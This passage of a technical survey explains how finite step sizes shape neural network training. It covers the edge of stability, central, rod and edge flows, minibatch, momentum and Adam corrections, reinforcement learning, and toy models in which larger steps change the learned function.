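| 5 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 25.0 |
| 10 | −4.05 | 8.2 | 21.1 |
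| 13 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 13.4 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 0.0005 | 12.8 |

At a minimum of this model, the sharpness is a² + b². For the first few steps, the error grows by half with each step, and a² + b² hardly changes. By step 10, the loss is more than a thousand times its starting value, and the large errors have begun to shrink the parameters. The run ends near (0.17, 3.58), with a sharpness of 12.8. Gradient flow from the same start ends near (0.12, 5.0), with a sharpness of 25.

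Implicit gradient regularisation cannot push training out of a local minimum, but in this run gradient descent started next to one and left it. The final sharpness was also well below the threshold of 20, because the oscillation was still large when the sharpness fell past 20.

### Central flow

The iterates at the edge of stability are jagged, but their average position moves smoothly. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, proposed a differential equation for that average:

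dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L(θ̄) + ½∇⟨H(θ̄), Σ⟩]

Time is again measured in steps, so η appears in front. H is the Hessian, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the oscillation, which describes how far and in which directions the iterates spread around θ̄. The expression ⟨H, Σ⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds the products. Half of this sum is the average extra loss from oscillating around θ̄ rather than staying there, so the centre moves to reduce both the loss at θ̄ and this extra loss. If the iterates oscillate in a single direction with mean squared size σ², the second term is (σ²/2)∇λ, the same push towards lower sharpness as before.

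The equation is not complete until something determines Σ. Cohen, Damian and colleagues require that

- no direction has a sharpness above 2/η;
- Σ is a genuine covariance matrix, with no negative variances;
- the iterates oscillate only in directions whose sharpness is exactly 2/η.

These conditions must continue to hold as θ̄ moves. Regis and Chewi compare them to those for a ball on a floor. The ball cannot go below the floor, and the floor can push the ball but not pull it, and only while the two touch.

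When a single direction is at the threshold, Σ can be worked out by hand. The sharpness stays constant if

σ² = −2(∇λ·∇L)/‖∇λ‖²

This equals 2r/(ηc), the average from the feedback loop. Substituting it into the equation for the centre gives

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L − ((∇λ·∇L)/‖∇λ‖²)∇λ]

The bracket contains the gradient with its component along ∇λ removed. The centre therefore still moves downhill, but only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged. If moving downhill would lower the sharpness anyway, the formula gives a negative σ², which is impossible, so Σ is zero and the centre follows gradient flow away from the boundary.

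Central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. If time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by η, the step size affects the flow only by setting this limit. As η shrinks, the region grows until its boundary no longer affects training.

The original derivation of central flow was heuristic. Berthier looked for a limit in which central flow becomes exact. Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g has a valley of minima and εh is a gentle slope along it, and lets ε go to zero. Letting η go to zero would not work, because the sharpness would then never reach 2/η. As ε goes to zero, three time scales separate. The iterates cross the valley at every step, a cycle of self-stabilisation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, a cycle takes roughly a hundred steps and the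 drift takes roughly ten thousand.

Central flow describes the drift in this limit. Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of equal size without bounding the remaining terms. The method also assumes that the limiting path never goes above the threshold, and Berthier notes that central flow fails for some artificial losses that break this assumption. The illustrations use losses with two, three and five parameters, so they test the mathematics but not how accurately it describes neural networks.

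### Rod flow and edge flow

Central flow holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η, so it leaves out the overshoots and spikes of a real run. Two models from 2026 include them. Rod flow, from Regis and Chewi, treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. Edge flow, introduced a few months later in Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026), simplifies this picture.

| Model | What it tracks | What determines the size of the oscillation |
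|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average position | The requirement that sharpness stay at or below 2/η |
| Rod flow | Midpoint of two consecutive iterates, and half the displacement between them | A differential equation that uses the gradients at both ends of the rod |
| Edge flow | Centre, direction and size of the oscillation, each with its own equation | Exponential growth when sharpness is above 2/η and decay when it is below |

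In both newer models, the centre moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. Self-stabilisation then follows from the equations without having to be imposed. Both models also take less computation to simulate than central flow. With four directions at the threshold, Regis and Chewi measured 17 milliseconds per iteration for rod flow and 296 for central flow, which has to solve for Σ at every iteration.

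Regis and Chewi first tested rod flow on the three networks in the table above, tracking gradient descent for 4,000 steps after the oscillation had become regular. Rod flow and central flow both stayed far closer to the real iterates than gradient flow did. Rod flow was more accurate than central flow on the convolutional network and less accurate on the other two. But Marion pointed out that this version of rod flow failed to stabilise when it had to pass through the onset of the edge of stability.

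Edge flow allows the sharpness to rise above 2/η. Marion tested it on four architectures, each trained on a small subset of CIFAR-10, and compared it directly with central flow on one of them, a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images with η = 0.02. Both flows predicted the training loss well. Edge flow also reproduced the sharpness overshooting 2/η and oscillating around it, though with some error in the timing. Once several directions had reached the threshold, the sharpness under real gradient descent settled somewhat above 2/η, so the threshold is only an approximate limit in practice.

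Marion also used edge flow to study the loss spikes at the onset, in a small network trained on 400 images. Edge flow has two step sizes. One is the η of the training run, which sets the sharpness threshold at 2/η, and the other is the step the computer takes when following the centre. Reducing only the second made the spikes disappear, while the sharpness still stabilised at 2/η. Marion concludes that the spikes are an artefact of moving the centre in coarse steps and are not essential to self-stabilisation.

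### One function behind the models

In their later paper, Regis and Chewi derive rod flow and central flow from a single function, the edge coupling, which Litman introduced earlier in 2026. It takes two parameter settings instead of one:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), a gradient descent step from θ to θ′. Setting its derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives a step from θ′ back to θ. Both conditions hold only if gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. Setting the derivative of the loss alone to zero finds only the points where gradient descent stays still.

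Regis and Chewi obtain a new version of rod flow by letting the midpoint move downhill on the edge coupling while the displacement between the two ends moves uphill. For central flow, they replace the loss near the midpoint with a quadratic and choose the Σ that maximises the result. Rod flow smooths out only the jumps from side to side, while central flow averages over a longer time and smooths out the cycles of self-stabilisation as well. Regis and Chewi checked this in a network with two directions at the threshold. At any moment the rod points in one direction, but it swings between the two. When they averaged its oscillation over 250 steps, its distance from the Σ of central flow fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06, where zero means identical.

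The new version also fixes the failure at the onset. The new rod leaves out the steady drift of the centre, which the old one included along with the oscillation. Regis and Chewi also had to give the rod a minimum length, because the oscillation in their equations decays to almost nothing before the threshold and then takes too long to grow back. In a real run, the computer's rounding errors, of the order of 10⁻⁸, stop the oscillation from decaying that far. Without these errors, the networks would have started to self-stabilise later.

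The experiments compared the models on three networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images: a fully connected network (156,710 parameters), a convolutional network (30,634) and a vision transformer (153,322). Each model started up to 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the threshold and ran for up to 3,000 steps afterwards. For plain gradient descent, every model stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the real iterates than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times more accurate than the next best model on the first two networks, and central flow was slightly better on the transformer. In a longer run on the fully connected network, the error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and roughly doubled with a third. Even then, rod flow and central flow remained more than ten times closer than gradient flow.

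The same derivation covers momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, and Adam, which also rescales the step for each parameter. For Adam with its usual momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η instead of 2/η and applies to sharpness adjusted for that rescaling. Both flows followed Adam 20 to 30 times more closely than its ordinary continuous-time limit did on the fully connected network and the transformer, and about six times more closely on the convolutional network.

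These fits are good, but the tests were on small problems. The largest network in Regis and Chewi's two papers has fewer than half a million parameters, and all the runs used full-batch gradients. Nobody has proved how close rod flow or central flow stays to the real iterates. The tests compare parameters, loss and sharpness, but don't measure what the networks do on new inputs.

### A correction and a limit

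When the sharpness is below 2/η, the step size adds a correction proportional to η, which bends the path of gradient descent slightly and fades as η shrinks. The step size also limits which minima gradient descent can settle in, because those sharper than 2/η are unstable. Gradient descent moves away from them even if it starts right beside one.

Central flow includes the limit but not the correction, because it is exactly gradient flow below the threshold. The original rod flow includes both. Its midpoint equation reduces to the small-step modified flow when the rod has zero length.

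The model f(x) = abx shows each effect separately. In the earlier run from (2.8, 3.5), only the correction mattered, because the limit at a step size of 0.025 is 80. From (0.1, 5), the correction is negligible because the error is small from the start. Runs with step sizes of 0.025 and 0.05 both end at a sharpness of 25.0, as gradient flow does. Doubling the step size to 0.1 lowers the limit from 40 to 20 and sets off the catapult.

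## What changes with minibatches, momentum, Adam and reinforcement learning?

The modified loss and the 2/η limit both describe plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but engineers almost always train large models with minibatches, usually with momentum or Adam. They often train in several stages, some of which use reinforcement learning. The small-step correction keeps a similar form with minibatches and momentum, but usually has the opposite sign with Adam. Nobody appears to have derived the correction for the standard reinforcement learning methods.

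### Minibatches

Suppose that training divides the dataset into m minibatches and takes one step on each during a pass through the data, called an epoch. Let Lₖ be the loss on minibatch k, so that L is the average of all the Lₖ. Smith and colleagues proved that, when steps are small, the average position after an epoch stays close to gradient flow on

L̃ = L + (η/4m) Σₖ‖∇Lₖ‖²

"Average" here means over every order in which the minibatches could come. Because the minibatch gradients average to ∇L, the sum splits into two penalties:

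L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

The middle term is the full-batch penalty, and the last term penalises disagreement between minibatches.

The formula comes from counting pairs of steps, as in the full-batch case. An earlier step on minibatch k changes the gradient of a later step on minibatch j, which adds η²∇²Lⱼ∇Lₖ to the total update. Minibatch k comes before j in half of the possible orders, so the average contribution is half of this term, plus half of the same term with j and k swapped. Gradient flow over the same training time also includes the effect of each minibatch on its own gradient. The penalty arises because SGD lacks these effects.

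A model with one parameter and two minibatches illustrates the effect of the disagreement term. The minibatch losses are L₁ = (3/2)(θ − 1)² and L₂ = ½(θ + 1)². Their average has its minimum at θ = 0.5, and full-batch gradient descent converges there at every stable step size. The two minibatch gradients are equal at θ = 2, so the disagreement penalty pulls θ towards 2. With η = 0.1, the modified loss has its minimum at 0.533, and SGD with random ordering settles at an average of 0.541. With a fixed order, the value at the end of each epoch depends on which minibatch comes first. It settles at 0.46 if L₁ is first and at 0.62 if L₂ is first. Rosca and Deisenroth derived a modified loss for a particular sequence of minibatches. This loss includes a term that favours agreement between each minibatch's gradient and the earlier ones.

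The disagreement penalty can therefore move the minimum, which the full-batch penalty cannot do, but only if the minibatches conflict. If one parameter setting fits every example exactly, all the minibatch gradients are zero there, and Smith and colleagues note that the two losses then have the same global minima. The penalty can then only affect which of those minima training reaches.

For minibatches of B examples, with B much smaller than the dataset, the disagreement penalty is proportional to η/B. Scaling the step size and the batch size in proportion leaves the penalty unchanged, which fits the engineers' rule of doing so. Smith and colleagues found that Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the same η/B had similar test accuracy, as long as B was not too large.

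The proof assumes that mη, the training time of a whole epoch, is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with minibatches of 32 and their best step size of 2⁻⁶, mη is about 24. So at realistic settings, the agreement they found between the best explicit penalty and the best step size is stronger evidence for the formula than the proof is. The proof also assumes that each example appears once per epoch, and it describes the average over orderings, not the spread between runs.

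#### Is it the steps or the noise?

Many researchers had attributed the benefits of large learning rates to minibatch noise. Smith and colleagues tested this by taking n consecutive steps of size η/n on each minibatch. To first order in η, this leaves the noise unchanged but divides the implicit penalty by n. In a Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, even though the second run took 16 times as many steps. Noise alone would not explain that drop. However, runs with larger n also became unstable at smaller step sizes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the implicit penalty from that of the stability limit. Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations contribute.

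In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only the disagreement penalty. They trained networks to classify the nodes of a large graph of products, which they divided at random into subgraphs. They either took a step on each subgraph or summed the subgraphs' gradients and took a single step.

| Test accuracy (%) | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
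|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 72.04 | 78.89 | 80.08 |
| Subgraphs, one combined step | 70.94 | 76.84 | 83.01 |
| Subgraphs, one step each | 77.70 | 82.60 | 83.15 |

Taking separate steps instead of one combined step improved SGD's result by almost seven points. With Adam, the difference was smaller than the uncertainty, so all of Adam's gain over training on the whole graph could come from cutting the graph into pieces. SGD's gain could also come from more training time per epoch, since separate steps cover more of it unless the combined step is correspondingly larger.

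### The stability limit with minibatches

Cohen and colleagues found that with minibatches the sharpness stays below 2/η, and that smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, and found one that they call Batch Sharpness:

E[∇L_BᵀH_B∇L_B] / E[‖∇L_B‖²]

Here L_B is the loss on a random minibatch, H_B is its Hessian, and E is the average over minibatches. The ratio measures how sharply each minibatch's loss curves along the step computed from that minibatch. In several networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size.

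SGD oscillates even in flat regions because its gradients are noisy. To distinguish this noise from instability, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the step size or batch size partway through training. When noise alone causes the oscillation, a larger step size only makes it wider. Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, a larger step size or a smaller batch set off a catapult. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old and the new 2/η at the time, so it cannot have determined stability.

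Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness settles lower. In the feedback loop behind self-stabilisation, the mean squared oscillation has to be 2r/(ηc) to cancel progressive sharpening, where r is the rate of sharpening and c is the squared gradient of the sharpness. Minibatch noise now supplies some of that oscillation. The average sharpness must therefore lie far enough below 2/η for the oscillation to shrink between kicks. In the notation used earlier, the gap is

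2/η − λ ≈ η²cσ²/(4r)

where σ² is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the sharpest direction. Smaller batches have a larger σ² and so a wider gap.

Liao and colleagues report that the formula matches the gaps they measured in networks trained on CIFAR-10, but two of Andreyev and Beneventano's findings suggest that it is incomplete. First, since σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, the gap would be too if r and c stayed fixed, but they found no power law that held across their runs. They argue that the final sharpness depends on the whole path of training, which would make r and c vary between runs. Second, they replaced minibatch sampling with artificial Gaussian noise, either equal in all directions or matched to SGD's noise for each parameter. Neither kind lowered the sharpness as real minibatches did, although the formula depends on the noise only through its variance. The artificial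 noise may have been too weak along the sharpest direction, so this result does not strictly contradict the formula.

Andreyev and Beneventano tested only image classification. They list language, reinforcement learning and the effect on the features a network learns as open questions.

### Momentum

Heavy-ball momentum adds β times the previous step to each new one. With the usual β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the parameters end up moving ten times as far per step as under plain gradient descent. Several groups have derived its full-batch modified equation, which Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, summarise. It follows the modified loss

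L̃ = L + (η/4) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)² × ‖∇L‖²

For β = 0.9 the penalty is 190 times stronger than without momentum. It is 19 times stronger than for plain gradient descent with a step size of 10η, which is a fairer comparison because both methods then cover the same distance per step.

Momentum also raises the stability limit. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives the classical full-batch limit as 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Plain gradient descent needs steps of 10η to move at the same speed, and its limit is then 0.2/η, 19 times lower. At equal speed, momentum therefore permits much sharper minima, although it pushes harder towards shallow slopes. Nesterov's variant, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, has a limit of about 1.36/η for the same β. With minibatches, the paper finds that both forms train at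 the edge of stochastic stability, with behaviour that depends on the batch size.

### Adam

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The constants β and ρ determine how slowly the two averages change, and a small constant ε prevents division by zero. When the gradient is steady, its size cancels out and each parameter moves by about η per step. Adam's continuous limit is therefore a flow that depends only on the signs of the gradient's components.

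Cattaneo and colleagues derived the correction to this flow. While the gradient's components are much larger than √ε, which they consider typical of most of training, the modified loss is

L̃ = L + (η/2) × [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. With the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999, so the coefficient is −990η. The penalty has become a reward for steep slopes.

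This happens because Adam uses old gradients. The average age of a gradient is 9 steps in the numerator of its update and 999 steps in the denominator, and the coefficient is exactly η(9 − 999). When the slopes become shallower, the denominator still contains larger values from hundreds of steps earlier, so Adam moves too little. When they become steeper, it moves too much. The correction would vanish if neither average used old gradients.

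The correction's sign can also change during training. Once the gradient's components become much smaller than √ε late in training, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and the correction penalises the squared gradient norm again. The same formula gives a penalty throughout training if β is larger than ρ, but few people use such settings.

Cattaneo and colleagues trained ResNets, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Test accuracy was worse at settings where the theory predicts a stronger bias toward steep slopes. This is consistent with the theory, but changing β or ρ affects more than this bias. The theorem keeps β and ρ fixed while the learning rate η shrinks, and its correction is small only if the gradient changes little over the thousand or so steps in Adam's average. Large learning rates may well break that condition.

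Raising Adam's learning rate therefore strengthens the bias toward steep slopes, but it also lowers the stability limit, which rules out the sharpest minima. Results about the learning rate in SGD may not hold for Adam, which is more commonly used to train language models.

### Several tasks at once or in sequence

When a network learns two tasks together, its loss is a sum, and squaring the gradient of a sum produces a cross term:

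(η/4)‖∇L₁ + ∇L₂‖² = (η/4)‖∇L₁‖² + (η/4)‖∇L₂‖² + (η/2)∇L₁·∇L₂

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, calls the cross term the conflict term. It is lowest when the gradients of the two tasks point in opposite directions. If both gradients have length 1, the whole penalty is η when they agree, η/2 when they are perpendicular and zero when they are opposed. So finite steps favour regions where the two gradients oppose each other and the shared parameters barely move. Dherin points out that existing methods for counteracting opposed gradients improve multitask training.

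Taking a step on L₁ and then one on L₂ removes the conflict term, on average over the two orders. For a particular order, another term remains:

(η/2)(∇²L₂∇L₁ − ∇²L₁∇L₂)

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two gradients. Multiplying it by η² gives the difference between the end points of the two orders. In the earlier example with two minibatches, the bracket equals −6, so with η = 0.1, swapping the order changes the parameter value at the end of an epoch by 0.06.

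Dherin conjectures, but does not test, that this term contributes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The analysis covers only two consecutive steps. A language model goes through many thousands of pretraining steps before fine-tuning begins, and the derivation does not show how the term would add up over stages of that length.

### Reinforcement learning

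In supervised learning, the training data stay the same whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines what data it collects, so each update changes the data used for the next one.

This would not matter if we could calculate the expected reward J(θ) exactly. Gradient ascent on J is gradient descent on −J, so the usual result would apply and the modified loss would be −J + (η/4)‖∇J‖². The added term favors shallow slopes, whether or not the policy there is good. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, only one of which earns a reward, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability that it chooses the rewarded one. The gradient is p(1 − p), which is close to zero both when the agent is nearly always right and when it is nearly always wrong. With η = 1, the added term slows learning by about 5% at p = 0.2 and speeds it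 up by about 5% at p = 0.8.

In practice, reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the gradient from experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, collects a batch of experience, takes many minibatch steps on it, then discards it and collects more. Smith and colleagues' result could roughly describe the steps taken on a single batch. But their proof assumes a fixed set of minibatches, whereas each new batch in PPO depends on the policy that the previous steps produced. PPO also clips its objective to discourage large changes in the policy, and the derivation fails at the kinks this creates.

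Many agents also have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the reward that will follow. Each network descends its own loss, but each loss depends on both sets of parameters, so training the pair is not gradient descent on any single loss.

The closest existing theory is about games. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, applied backward error analysis to two players that update at the same time. If the players have parameters φ and ψ and losses L₁ and L₂, the first player follows

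dφ/dt = −∇_φ L₁ − (η/4)∇_φ‖∇_φ L₁‖² − (η/2)(∂(∇_φ L₁)/∂ψ)∇_ψ L₂

The term with η/4 is the familiar gradient penalty. The term with η/2 is an interaction term that arises because the first player uses the second player's old parameters for the whole step. For an actor, the interaction term would depend on how strongly a change in the critic alters the actor's gradient. The critic has a matching term, because a change in the actor alters both the values the critic must learn to predict and the states it learns from.

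Interaction terms can make a game that is stable in continuous time unstable with finite steps. Suppose φ changes at the rate ψ − 0.05φ and ψ at the rate −φ − 0.05ψ. In continuous time, the two players spiral in towards zero. With simultaneous steps, they still converge at η = 0.05, but at η = 0.2 their distance from zero grows by 1% per step. The threshold is close to η = 0.1. Each player's own loss has a curvature of 0.05, for which gradient descent alone would be stable up to a step size of 40, so the instability can't be predicted from either player's sharpness.

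Rosca and colleagues show that in zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain, the interaction terms from finite step sizes push each player to increase the other's gradient norm. They tested this on zero-sum generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. When the two players had equal learning rates, replacing simultaneous gradient steps with a Runge–Kutta method, which follows the continuous path much more accurately, improved the images. Adding explicit penalties that cancel the interaction terms also improved them. This is unusually direct evidence that discretisation itself affects what a system produces, although the reported curves cover only the best 10% of runs. With another common generator loss, which makes the game non-zero-sum, switching from simultaneous to alternating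 updates made little difference.

Actor and critic do not generally form a zero-sum game either, so the interaction terms may not be gradients and there may be no modified loss. Rosca and Deisenroth's fixed-gradient approach does give a modified loss, but only for one step at a time. The theorem for simultaneous updates does not require either player to follow a gradient, so it could in principle cover critics that learn from their own predictions, though it would still leave out sampling noise.

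No modified-equation analysis of PPO or of ordinary policy-gradient methods appears to have been published. *Convergence of policy gradient methods for finite-horizon exploratory linear-quadratic control problems* (2022) uses the phrase "implicit regularisation" in a different sense, to mean that the updates keep the policy within certain limits without an explicit projection.

The nearest attempt is an unfinished blog post, Shigida and Yu (2025), *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*. It analyses a simplified form of GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Shigida and Yu compare making both changes in one step with making them in separate steps. They find that separate steps favour agreement between the two gradients, which is the conflict term with its sign reversed.

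This was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, with school mathematics problems. Training diverged with combined steps but not with separate steps. However, the separate steps used half the learning rate, which alone could have prevented the divergence. The good answers came from another model and the bad ones were copies with errors added, so Llama never learned from its own answers. The experiment therefore leaves out the feedback between policy and data that makes reinforcement learning different.

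## Does a different step size give different behaviour or only different weights?

A different step size can change a model's behaviour or only its weights. It changes behaviour only if it leads training to a minimum that computes a different function. Two toy examples show these cases. Both use full-batch gradients and run until the model fits the data.

### Different weights, same function

For the training example x = 1 and y = 1, the earlier model f(x) = abx has the loss L = ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow starting from a = 2.5 and b = 0 ends near (2.53, 0.40), where the sharpness a² + b² is about 6.6.

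With η = 0.5, the stability limit 2/η is 4, so gradient descent cannot settle there. It takes a violent route to a different minimum:

| Step | a | b | ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.13 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.17 | −1.41 | −1.65 | 3.51 |
| 3 | −0.69 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.71 | −0.50 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 9 | −1.06 | −0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both weights now have the opposite sign from the flow's, and the sharpness is 2.0 instead of 6.6. But ab = 1 at both end points, so the two models give the same output, x, for every input x.

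Only the product ab affects the output, so the same function can be flat or sharp depending on the values of a and b. The sharpness is 2 when a = b = 1, and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. For any step size below 1, some choice of a and b that gives this function is stable.

### A different function

Now suppose that a model can use two cues, properties of the input that each predict the right output during training. Its output is u²x₁ + v²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the cues. In every training example they appear together, with strengths s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, and the right output is 1. The loss is

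L = ½(s₁u² + s₂v² − 1)²

Let p = s₁u² be the share of the output that the strong cue carries once the model fits the data. Every p from 0 to 1 fits equally well. The sharpness at a minimum is the squared length of the output's gradient, which works out as

4(s₁p + s₂(1 − p)) = 2 + 6p

So a model that relies only on the strong cue has a sharpness of 8, and one that relies only on the weak cue has a sharpness of 2. Each p has one set of weights, apart from the signs of u and v, which don't affect the output, so the sharpness depends on the function itself.

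Training starts from u = v = 0.1. The strong cue has the steeper gradient, so its weight grows faster, and gradient flow ends with nearly all the output coming from that cue. With η = 0.4, the stability limit is 5, and no solution with p above 0.5 is stable. Gradient descent first moves toward the strong cue, then overshoots and oscillates. Over many oscillations, the weak cue gradually contributes more of the output.

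| Training | Share p of the strong cue | Sharpness | Output when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.987 | 7.9 | 0.97 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 0.985 | 7.9 | 0.97 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.4 | about 0.475 | about 4.9 | about −0.05 |

The last column gives the output, 2p − 1, for a new input in which the strong cue keeps its training value and the weak cue has its sign reversed. The two models agreed on everything during training, but if a positive output means "yes", the gradient flow model answers yes to this input, as the strong cue indicates, and the model trained with η = 0.4 narrowly answers no.

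Lowering the step size later does not undo the shift. If η drops from 0.4 to 0.1 after 20 steps, training ends at p ≈ 0.82. Every solution is stable at η = 0.1, but nothing pushes the model back along the line of minima.

In this example, either cue could be the intended one. Larger steps help if the weak cue is the object and the strong cue is a distracting background, but they do harm if the roles are reversed. "Strong" also refers only to the numbers in the training data, so an engineer could change which cue is stronger by rescaling the inputs.

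A step size can exclude a function only if every set of weights that computes it is too sharp. Replacing u² with a₁b₁ and v² with a₂b₂ gives this model the redundancy of the first one, so many sets of weights compute the same function. Uneven weights increase the sharpness, but no choice of weights brings it below 2(s₁p + s₂(1 − p)), or 1 + 3p. At η = 0.4, every function therefore has a stable set of weights. At η = 0.8, the sharpness limit falls to 2.5, which again rules out every p above 0.5.

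### Diagonal linear networks

The two-cue model is a diagonal linear network, a type of model that theorists have studied closely. Such a network multiplies each input xᵢ by a product of weights, uᵢvᵢ, and adds up the results, so it computes a linear function with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. As in the model abx, the step size can affect the solution because training adjusts uᵢ and vᵢ rather than adjusting βᵢ directly.

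Most of this work concerns sparse regression, where there are more inputs than training examples and only a few inputs influence the right answer. Infinitely many sets of coefficients βᵢ fit the data, and they give different predictions on new examples. The solution gradient flow reaches depends on α, the scale of the initial weights. When α is small (the rich regime), gradient flow nearly minimises Σ|βᵢ|, which favours sparse solutions. When α is large (the kernel regime), it nearly minimises Σβᵢ², which spreads the coefficients over many inputs.

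Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that training with finite steps ends where gradient flow would end from a smaller initialisation, apart from a small perturbation. For each input i, the effective initial scale is given by

αᵢ² = α² exp(−Σₖ q(ηgₖ))

where gₖ is the slope of the loss along βᵢ at step k, and q(x) = −ln|1 − x²|, which is close to x² when x is small. The result holds for any sequence of step sizes, with or without minibatches, as long as training converges to a perfect fit. Even and colleagues also proved that it does converge if the steps are below a certain size.

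A smaller effective initialisation might seem to guarantee a sparser solution, but the reduction differs between inputs. When α is small, training approximately minimises

ln(1/α) Σ|βᵢ| + Σ Gᵢ|βᵢ|

where Gᵢ is the sum Σₖ q(ηgₖ) for input i. An input with a large Gᵢ carries an extra penalty. With the full dataset, the slopes at the start of training are largest for the inputs that really matter, so large steps penalise exactly those inputs. With one random example per step, the squared slopes average out to roughly the same size for every input, so the extra penalty is nearly uniform and does favour sparse solutions.

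In experiments by Even and colleagues with 20 training examples and 30 inputs, of which 3 mattered, raising the step size lowered the test loss of SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent. Minibatch noise therefore reversed the effect of larger steps on behaviour. Some of their explanation is less secure than their main theorem. They observed but did not prove that the first few steps largely determine which inputs receive the extra penalty, and they describe their account of the edge of stability as insight rather than formal statement.

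The two-cue model follows the full-batch pattern. A solution that relies only on the strong cue is close to the sparse one, and large steps spread the model's reliance across both cues.

Large steps can also have the opposite effect in full-batch training. In *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks*, Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022) show that when the inputs do not average to zero, large steps can take gradient descent to a sparse solution even from an initialisation at which gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime. Their proof uses the fact that a minimum that is stable at a large step size must have a small weighted sum of the |βᵢ|, which is much like the floor 2(s₁p + s₂(1 − p)) in the two-cue model. They prove that a small sum leads to good predictions in sparse regression.

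Whether large steps favour or oppose sparse solutions therefore depends on the data, the initialisation and the noise. Recent work has extended the theory to more layers but not yet to more flexible functions. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut analyse discrete steps for any number of layers, first with coefficients of the form βᵢ = uᵢᴸ for L layers and then with differences of two such terms. They too have to assume bounds on the step size, and the trained model is still a linear function of its inputs.

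### Smoother functions in small ReLU networks

ReLU networks can compute nonlinear functions. If a network has one input and one hidden layer, its graph is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. With enough hidden units, the graph can pass through every training point in infinitely many ways, some nearly straight between the points and others zigzagging wildly.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out which of these graphs gradient descent can settle on. If the kinks don't coincide with training points, a stable solution must satisfy

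∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

Because the graph is straight between kinks, the integral is a sum over kinks of the change of slope at each kink multiplied by a weight g at that position. Larger steps lower the right-hand side, so they permit only smoother functions. The limit is 9.5 at η = 0.1 and 1.5 at η = 0.5.

Many sets of weights compute the same f, with different sharpness. Mulayoff and colleagues prove that even the flattest has a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f″|g. The sharpness of a stable minimum cannot exceed 2/η, so ∫|f″|g is at most 1/η − 1/2 at any stable minimum. This bound applies to SGD as well as full-batch training, whatever the initialisation.

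The weight g is large in the middle of the training data and small near the edges. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so their standard deviation is 1. At the centre, g is about 0.29, so with η = 0.5 a single kink there can change the slope by at most about 5. At x = 1.5, g is about 0.001, and the limit for the same step size is about 1,500. Beyond the last training point, g is zero, so stability doesn't restrict smoothness there. A large step size can therefore constrain how a network behaves between training points without constraining what it does outside their range, which matters for misgeneralisation.

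In a small experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues also trained a network with full-batch gradient descent and tripled the step size near a minimum. The loss jumped, and training settled in another minimum. The new function passed through the same training points but was smoother. The two runs had been identical until the step size changed, so that change caused the difference in the function.

Later papers have extended the result:

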